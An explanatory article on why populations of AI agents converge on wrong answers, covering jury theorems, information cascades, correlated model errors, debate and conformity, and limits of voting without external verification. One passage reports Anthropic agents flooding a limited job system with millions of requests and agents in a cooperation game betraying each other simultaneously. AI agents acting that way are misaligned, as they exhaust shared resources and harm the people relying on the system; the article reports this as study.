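# Why populations of AI agents can agree on wrong answers, and what makes their shared work improve or decay

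## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to compound or to collapse?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the model reads a history of what it has done and seen, picks the next action, and adds the result to that history. An agent population is a set of agents that read one another's messages or work. Populations range from three or four agents in a debate to millions of accounts on a platform.

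Developers build populations of AI agents hoping to get better work from many agents than from one, and sometimes they do. But the messages that agents exchange can also leave them all confident in the same mistake. The two outcomes can look much alike to an observer who sees only the messages.

### Ways of grouping agents

The simplest arrangement is a vote, in which several agents answer the same question separately and a program picks the most common answer. The agents can be different models, or the same model answering several times, which researchers call self-consistency. They never see one another's answers, so they barely count as a population, but researchers usually use voting as the baseline for judging other arrangements.

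In a debate, the agents do see one another's answers. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes agents that criticise each other's outputs and refine their own reasoning over repeated rounds. In a typical version, from *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), three solvers read all the earlier outputs, revise their answers, and choose a final answer by majority vote.

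In a third design, a lead agent, or orchestrator, directs sub-agents, and nobody votes. The AI company Anthropic built its Research product this way, with a lead agent that plans the search and hands parts of it to specialised sub-agents working in parallel. In the centralised set-up of *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, specialists in mathematics, science and code report to an orchestrator, which sends back feedback and writes the answer itself in the last round, so an orchestrator with poor judgement can override three correct specialists. Hybrid designs also let the sub-agents read each other's work. Central control was the usual choice in 2025, at least among the deployed systems on one software platform that *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) discusses.

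Open communities have no such centre. Agents post to a shared forum or archive, and other agents use what they find there. In one experiment, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents a virtual machine, access to a common forum and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

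### Why a group might do better than one agent

One reason to use a group of agents is to divide the work. A model can attend to only so much text at once, and Anthropic found that multi-agent systems did well on tasks with more information than one agent could hold, or with many parts that could run in parallel. It found them a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's steps, such as most coding tasks. The other reason is that different agents may make different mistakes, and comparing their answers should then expose some of them.

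A fair comparison between one agent and a group has to hold the computing budget constant, since ten agents otherwise use roughly ten times the computation of one. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, groups under a lead agent did 80.8% better than a single agent. But on planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, separate agents whose outputs were pooled did 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. These findings are only tendencies, as the statistical model behind them accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance.

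*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning this comparison into a standard measure called collaboration gain, which is the group's performance divided by the best that one agent can achieve on the same total budget. A value above 1 means that the collaboration itself improved performance. If the value is 1 or lower, any improvement over an agent with a smaller budget came only from using more computation.

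### Compounding, collapsing and stagnating

Collaboration gain measures a population at one point in time. When a population runs for weeks and keeps an archive, we can also ask whether its work improves as the archive grows. Three working terms describe the possible outcomes.

A population of AI agents compounds when its earlier work makes its later work more accurate or more capable, as measured by a check outside the population. It collapses when agreement or volume of output grows while accuracy or useful variety falls. It stagnates when it keeps producing output but its later work doesn't get better.

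All three terms describe a trend, so they don't apply to a single vote, however accurate. Different terms can fit different parts of a population's work. A forum of programming agents might compound on code, where tests catch errors, and collapse in its discussions of which research direction looks promising. Steady output is hard to classify on its own. Anthropic's 45 agents found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which could mean that the later agents gained nothing from the earlier ones, or that they got better just fast enough to offset the growing scarcity of easy flaws.

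AI researchers also use "collapse" in the established term "model collapse", which means the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. Model collapse takes place in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A population of agents can collapse in the sense used here even if all the weights stay fixed and only the text the agents read changes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

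The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a group in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. The group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty.

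The reasoning resembles repeated tosses of a coin with a bias towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share of correct ones settles near p, and if p is above one half, so is the majority. For n voters, n being odd, the exact probability is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, that exactly four are right 36.0%, and that all five are right 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, a large improvement on 70%.

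Now suppose the question is harder, or misleading, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. The same calculation gives the majority a 31.7% chance of being right. The vote still amplifies whichever way the voters lean, but they now lean towards the wrong answer, so adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

One might reply that nobody would convene a panel of agents that are wrong more often than not. But an agent's average accuracy can hide a good deal. Imagine agents that are right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is 70%, as in the first example, yet the group behaves quite differently:

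| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% on every question | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 90% on three-fifths of questions, 40% on the rest | 70.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% |

In the mixed case, voting helps most with three voters, and a group of eleven does slightly worse than a single agent. A very large group would score 60%, because it would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who are competent overall are almost certain to be incompetent on some specific kinds of problem, such as trials where seemingly honest witnesses are lying. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) derives a similar result for language models: the best accuracy a very large ensemble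 can reach depends only on how deceptive the question is.

The theorem's other weak point is its assumption that voters err independently. Voters who never communicate can still share evidence, training or habits of thought, and AI agents often have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all built on one underlying model, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. Their majority vote reached 87.7%. The paper treats this as consistent with Condorcet under weak correlation, but three independent classifiers of that quality would have reached about 94% on a two-way choice. The vote therefore improved on the best single classifier by roughly an eighth as much as it would have if the errors were independent.

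The theorem also assumes only two possible answers. With many, the votes scatter and a majority may never form. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), ensembles of 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases with over 100 candidate diseases, and majority voting beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

### Information cascades

Condorcet's voters decide separately, but agents in a debate or on a forum usually see what others have already concluded. This creates a different source of error, which can arise even when everyone starts with independent evidence and reasons well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own private information.

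Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt a new product. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not why. The product is bad, but Ann's evidence happens to be favourable, so she adopts it. Bob's evidence is unfavourable. He can infer what Ann saw, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out for him, and he tosses a coin, which comes up "adopt". Carol's evidence is also unfavourable, but she knows that Ann had favourable evidence and that Bob probably did too. She correctly calculates a 57% chance that the product is good, so she adopts it.

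Carol would have adopted the product whatever her evidence was, so her choice gives the next person no new information. Dan and Eve, who both hold unfavourable evidence, are in the same position as Carol and also adopt it. Five people have now adopted a bad product without making any error of reasoning, although four of their five pieces of evidence counted against it.

This outcome is fairly common. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, people late in such a line end up in a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the chance that each person's own evidence is right. For p = 70%, that is 75.3%. A line of a thousand people therefore does worse than a majority vote of three independent people, which is right 78.4% of the time. The loss comes entirely from people passing on their choices without the evidence behind them. If each person could also see the earlier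 evidence, a long line would almost certainly get the answer right.

In theory, cascades are fragile because they rest on very little evidence, and a single new public fact can break them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents recover as easily, using 13 models. Agents took turns choosing four of 48 newly generated songs by title, reading the lyrics, and deciding which to recommend. In some populations, each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had, while other populations worked blind, without these counts. Blind populations of the same model produced nearly identical rankings, but the rankings of populations that saw the counts diverged. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later popularity better than the songs' appeal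 to blind agents did, for all 13 models.

The researchers compared this with an older experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar music. Among the human groups, popularity moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 cases. Among the model populations, it sometimes moved towards that appeal and sometimes away from it, and the average change was close to zero under the stronger form of influence. The comparison is loose, since the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. More capable models also herded less, with GPT-5 close to the human level, so newer models may herd even less on a task this simple. Because a song has no correct answer, the experiment can show agents departing from their independent judgement, which a wrong cascade requires, but it can't show them agreeing on a wrong answer.

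*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) proposes testing for a cascade by checking whether the earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. In its experiments with large models, later agents agreed with the first one more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of its errors. The low correction rate is more worrying than the high agreement rate, which alone would prove little because similar models might have given the same answer separately.

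### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Under Condorcet's assumptions, agreement among advisers is a sound reason for confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a unanimous panel of K independent advisers is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K), where p is the chance that one adviser is right and q = 1 − p. For five advisers, this probability is 98.6% if each is 70% accurate, but 11.6% if each is 40% accurate. The vote is five to nothing in both cases, so an observer who does not already know how reliable the advisers are on this kind of question cannot tell which case applies.

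On misleading questions, the larger the majority, the more likely it is to be wrong. If five independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, a three-to-two majority is right 40% of the time, a four-to-one majority about 23%, and a unanimous panel 11.6%. Disagreement is also an unreliable sign that the majority is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61% of cases.

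Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If an agent attaches 90% confidence to a hundred claims and about ninety are true, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy, since an agent that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but often wrong. A population that always talks until everyone agrees in effect expresses the same high confidence in every answer, so it is badly calibrated unless it is nearly always right. For example, in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), populations of four of the eight models tested reliably reached confident agreement on objectively false claims, regardless of which agents could communicate with each other.

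Measuring accuracy or calibration therefore requires a standard from outside the vote to compare the answers with. Jury theorems also assume such a standard, a fact that makes one answer correct regardless of how the group decides. For agents, the practical counterpart is an external verifier, a check whose result does not depend on the agents' opinions. Examples include a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic, a test suite that runs the code, and a laboratory measurement. A second agent reviewing a bug report uses an external verifier if it runs the attack against the software and records whether the software fails, but not if it only reads the report and finds it convincing.

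An external verifier can still be wrong or incomplete. A test suite catches only the bugs that someone wrote a test for, and a proof checker cannot detect that the agents proved the wrong theorem. The advantage of an external verifier is that agreement among agents does not affect its result, so code that fails a test still fails when a thousand agents agree that it works.

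## Why do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer, even though the companies employ different people and keep many of their methods secret. Taking a majority vote among these models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

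Common origin explains some of this. On the larger leaderboard, pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often, by about seven percentage points in each case. But pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Using a different measure, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither study isolates the cause. Companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, which could teach them the same misconceptions. Capable models may also get ordinary questions right and fail mostly on misleading ones, where one wrong option is plausible enough that they all choose it.

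Models sometimes appear to make the same mistake because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them missed. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and some of this agreement reflected errors in the test. Measured error correlations therefore include some cases in which the models were right.

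### Measuring shared errors

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Unlike some older measures, theirs also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

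Models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. If five models give five different wrong answers, no majority forms and a program can flag the question for checking, but if they all give the same wrong answer, the result looks like a consensus. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure both whether models fail together and whether their wrong answers match. They also estimate chance agreement from how the other models in their study answered each question, so a match on a wrong option that nearly every model chooses counts for less.

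### The effective number of independent voters

A standard formula converts the correlation between agents' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between two agents' errors, averaged over every pair. Each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. The value of r is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together.

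*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how many independent agents a correlated group is equivalent to. If every agent has accuracy p, the average of n independent marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of marks has correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The average then varies as much as it would with only n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents.

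With five agents and r = 0.5, the formula gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent voters. With 100 agents, it gives 100/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or 1.98. The 95 extra agents therefore add less than a third of an independent voter, and the total stays below 1/r, which is 2 here, however many agents are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On 1,000 such items the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if they had been independent, fewer than one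 such item would be expected. On two similar datasets, the majority vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best judge, although a user would not know in advance which judge was best.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, even for sentences that people read in different ways. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect a consistent reading that most of the annotators didn't share. But other panels produce similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for a model already on the panel added less than a new family would. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which caps the panel's worth at between 1.4 and 2.0 independent votes. A panel worth so few votes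 can still be useful, as the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its members.

The formula also simplifies by treating all pairs as equally correlated. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it describes the averaging of errors. It doesn't give the probability that a majority is right, which can differ greatly between groups with the same accuracy and correlation.

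The formula assigns 1.98 effective voters to any group of 100 agents with r = 0.5, but the majority can be right much more often in one such group than in another. In both groups described here, each agent is right 70% of the time overall. In group A, the agents all give one shared answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, and both the shared and the independent answers have a 70% chance of being right. In group B, every agent is right on 54% of the questions, and each has an independent 35% chance of being right on the rest. The majority is right about 85% of the time in group A but only about 54% of the time in group B. Group B does worse because its errors are concentrated on misleading questions, where each agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

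### Consensus without verification

A better way of counting the votes might still recover the truth from agents with correlated errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open models from three families, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion weights. The models answered questions with two possible answers from four benchmarks:

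- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether an everyday scenario makes sense
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 forecasts of events that took place after the models' training data ended

Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The researchers also pooled the five models' answers at the higher temperature, which gave up to 125 votes per question.

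They compared five rules for choosing an answer. One was a plain majority vote, and another took the answer with the highest stated confidence. Two more weighted each vote, one by the model's stated confidence and the other by how popular the model expected its answer to be. Under the last, the "surprisingly popular" rule, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted is chosen.

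The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do. "No" gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no" against a large majority. This works only if some respondents know the truth and also foresee the majority's mistake.

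None of the five rules consistently improved on a single answer. Majority voting raised GPT-oss-20B's score from 74.0% to 79.9% on BoolQ, but lowered it from 62.5% to 38.9% on Com2Sense. A drop that large is possible when a model favours the wrong answer on most questions but still gives the right one fairly often, because the vote discards those right answers. On the forecasts, every rule scored about as well as guessing.

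On Humanity's Last Exam, individual answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models failed, which partly explains why the models tended towards the same wrong answers. The surprisingly popular rule didn't correct this tendency. Reversing its choices gave 80% accuracy, which suggests that there was no informed minority of models for the rule to identify. An appendix to the paper reports large gains from the rule on this benchmark, but the paper's accuracy tables show none. The models were also better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging what was true.

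The experiment is too small to rule out modest benefits. With 100 questions per benchmark, the margins of error are roughly eight to ten percentage points either way, so a steady gain of two or three points could go unnoticed. The models were also weaker than the best ones available in 2026. Still, the results show that none of these rules can be relied on to replace an external verifier. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of the paper, suggests using agreement more modestly, as a possible warning that a question needs further checking.

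### The random-string control

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then replaced the questions with 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told the models to choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was correct, so the models' knowledge of the world could not help. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall preferences for each letter would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa reached 0.35 for some pairs. The pattern was similar at temperatures of zero and one.

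The control matters because two models can make the same error on a real question for several reasons. Both may have learned the same false claim, or the question may be badly worded. Neither explanation applies to a random string, so at least some agreement must come from similar ways of responding to text. Kappa already corrects for a general tendency to pick, say, the letter B, so the models were reacting similarly to particular strings. For example, they might tend to pick a letter that appears in the string.

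Two models can therefore agree even when neither has any evidence. The control doesn't show how much of the shared error on real questions arises this way. It also doesn't rule out the training data as a cause, since similar data could teach models similar habits of choosing as well as similar facts.

### Copies of the same agent

Many agent populations consist of copies of a single model, which makes their choices even less independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, where each agent could build anything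 impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents' tendency to make the same choices causes problems when a group needs its members to act differently. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

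These are examples of what can happen. There was no human comparison group, so we can't tell how much more alike the agents were than people would be. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Anthropic's models. Added randomness seems to help little. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared the two temperature settings they used, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

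### A ceiling on choosing among answers

A system that chooses among agents' answers will fail on any question that every agent gets wrong, even if it always picks a correct answer when there is one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) expresses this as a limit. If β is the share of questions on which all the models fail, no system that outputs one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The limit applies to every kind of vote, and to routers, which are programs that send each question to the model they rate most likely to answer it well. It also applies to a debate if the final answer is always one of the original ones.

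Developers more often look at the average correlation between pairs of models. Chen proves that pairwise figures cannot determine β once there are three or more models. A small example shows why. Suppose that two pools of three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions:

| Question | Models that fail in pool X | Models that fail in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
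| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model fails on two of the four questions and each pair fails together on exactly one, so the pairwise correlation is zero. In pool X, all three models never fail on the same question, so the ceiling is 100%. In pool Y, they all fail on one question, which lowers the ceiling to 75%. A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a better majority vote. If models that fail together give the same wrong answer, the vote gets only one question right in pool X but three in pool Y.

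Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of models, and it predicted only 2.3%. There was no gap for pairs of models, but it widened as the pool grew, as one would expect if every model fails the same few problems. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five, or 7.9%.

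These rates are based on few joint failures, and the 95% confidence interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Strict automatic grading may also have inflated the mathematics rate. The best single model scored 83.6% on these problems, which come from the MATH-500 benchmark, but leading models had passed 95% on that benchmark by early 2025.

Question format also made a large difference. Of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, there were none that all 52 models tested got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, all the models failed on ten of them, or 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right letter by luck, so a high share of multiple-choice questions that at least one model gets right is weak evidence of what the models know.

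A system may also fall far short of its ceiling. On an easier mix of benchmarks, a perfect router would have beaten the best of 15 models by 4.4 percentage points, but the four routers that Chen tried gained almost nothing. The text of a question gave little indication of which model would be right. Majority voting among three models scored an average of 2 points below the best of the three on the easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Diversity helped only when the models were about equally accurate, in which case three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

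### Why pooled estimates can do better

The ceiling doesn't apply to an average of numbers, because an average can be closer to the truth than any of the individual answers. Suppose the true value is 100 and two models guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105. If they guess 120 and 130 instead, each guess is as far from the truth as before, but the average is 125.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the gain with an exact identity:

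squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − average squared distance of the guesses from their own average

If the true value is 100, guesses of 80 and 130 have an average squared error of 650 and a variance of 625, so the squared error of their mean is 650 − 625 = 25. Guesses of 120 and 130 have the same average squared error but a variance of only 25, so the squared error of their mean is 650 − 25 = 625. The mean's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of the guesses, and it is lower by exactly their variance, which measures how much they disagree, but averaging doesn't remove any error that the models share.

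Wrong multiple-choice answers can't cancel out the way errors in numerical estimates can. If one model answers A and another answers B when the truth is C, voting between them can't produce C. Differing wrong answers help only by splitting the wrong votes, so that the correct answer can win with fewer votes. Scoring also differs, because an estimate improves whenever it moves closer to the truth, but in a vote between two options, raising the right answer's share from 20% to 45% still returns the wrong one.

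Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked three models for eight estimates, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. Averaging 30 answers, ten from each model, reduced the error on all eight. The subway estimate improved most, from an error of 109.5% for the typical single answer to 72.1%. But an average can't have a larger absolute error than the typical answer in it, so some improvement was certain. In a harder comparison, against the average of one model's repeated answers, the three-model average had a smaller error on only three of the eight tasks. For the subway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had an error of 40.7%.

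Mixing models helps most when their biases run in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate weights and prices from photographs. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any of them. Across the tasks, the median beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Individual models were sometimes more accurate, but none was consistently best, and repeated answers from the same model added little.

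Forecasts fall between the two kinds of question. The event either happens or it doesn't, but models can state probabilities, which can be averaged. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 models on 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. Combining the forecasts with weights learned from earlier questions gave a lower Brier score than any single model or simple average. The human prediction market that supplied the questions was still substantially more accurate.

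Combining forecasts from several models helps more when the models differ. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models made such similar football forecasts that averaging them improved the typical Brier score, which was above 0.5, by only 0.0047. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Removing Grok 4 hurt the best team's score the most. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. They chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

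Diversity can reduce errors on questions with fixed answers too, if developers choose the models for it. Tieman and Markou used file compression to compare how 38 models wrote their responses to unrelated prompts, since two responses with similar structure compress better together than two that differ. On all ten benchmarks tested, pairs that wrote differently were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones. A group gave no answer unless at least three members agreed, so some of the improvement probably came from diverse groups giving no answer where more uniform groups would have agreed on a mistake.

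## Why does discussion turn a shared mistake into a confident consensus?

In experiments, discussion usually moves agents towards whichever answer was most popular at the start. It could still help where correlated errors limit voting. If agents explain their reasoning, one of them might notice a flaw in another's, and the group could end up right even though most of its members started out wrong.

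### One round of debate

In a debate, each agent first answers the question alone. A program then shows every agent the others' answers, and each agent keeps or revises its own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three agents exchange answers and short explanations for two such rounds before a majority vote.

Whether a round of discussion helps depends on how often agents correct wrong answers, how often they abandon right ones, and how many were right to begin with. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of the same small model. On hard college-level questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. At these rates, a round increases the number of right answers only if fewer than about 59% of agents start out right. If 50 of 100 agents start out right,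 the round produces about nine corrections and six losses. If 80 do, it produces about four corrections and ten losses.

Other models did much worse. On mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, copies of Ministral-3-8B abandoned 70% of their right answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the extra text from other agents disrupted the model's reasoning. Conformity, which means changing an answer because others gave a different one, doesn't seem to be the main cause, because agreement among the agents fell.

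Agents are also more easily misled than corrected. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared unanimous panels of peers with panels whose members disagreed. Unanimously wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimously right peers increased beneficial ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably prevent this. When Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, the agents in many cases made more harmful revisions.

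### How much of the change is conformity?

Models often change their answers when asked the same question twice, even with no new information, so an experiment that counts every change as conformity will exaggerate the influence of peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured this with GPT-4o on difficult multiple-choice questions. When the model reconsidered alone, it changed 37% of its answers on one benchmark and 39% on another. Seeing its peers' answers added seven to ten percentage points, and seeing their reasoning as well added about four more. Of the answers the model kept when reconsidering alone, about 29% changed to a peer's answer once it could see what its peers had chosen.

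Peers influence which way models change their verdicts more than whether they change them. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same items, saw one another's verdicts, and judged again. Of 270 changed verdicts, 260 moved towards the majority that the model had just seen. Many of the models would have changed their verdicts on a second look anyway, but without peers they would not have moved so consistently in that direction.

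Over several rounds, these changes remove most of the disagreement. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents for twelve rounds. Of the groups that began with some disagreement, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the agents only reflected on their own answers. Of the shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, 73% to 83% settled on the original majority's answer. These debates mostly produced the same answer as an initial majority vote, but removed the dissent that could have warned an observer to check it.

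Agents that give in to pressure also become confident in their new answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. At first, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 and the suggested wrong answer 0.06. Afterwards, it gave the wrong answer an average of 0.92. An observer who treats this confidence as evidence would count the majority's opinion twice. A wrong answer repeated in the prompt with no speaker attached moved the model more than one named speaker did, so the pressure need not come from several peers.

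### Why agents can't filter out their harmful revisions

One remedy is to let agents revise their answers but block harmful revisions. Hu (2026) proves in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is the same task as knowing whether the first answer was right. The proof covers only cases in which an agent changed its answer. Such a change is, by definition, harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so any rule that separates harmful changes from the rest separates correct first answers from incorrect ones equally well.

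In one of Hu's runs, a model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. A filter could have blocked the switch only by recognising that the first answer was correct, and a filter able to do that could have answered the question itself.

The proof holds, but Hu calls every change away from a wrong answer beneficial, even though an agent may just swap one wrong answer for another on a question with four options.

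Hu measured how well an agent's own signals, such as its stated confidence or its internal activations, indicate whether it was right. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Across six model families, the best signal's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

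A filter with these values could be useful but would make mistakes. Under the standard statistical model in Hu's appendix, a filter with an AUROC of 0.64 would catch 60% of harmful revisions at its best setting, but would block 40% of beneficial ones. At 0.89, it would catch 81% and block 19%.

Hu tried several ways to do better. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising scored 0.46, which is about chance. Combining three confidence signals did no better than using the best one alone. Scores levelled off between 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Hu also pushed the model's activations along the direction associated with being correct. Within the normal range, this changed how often the model revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

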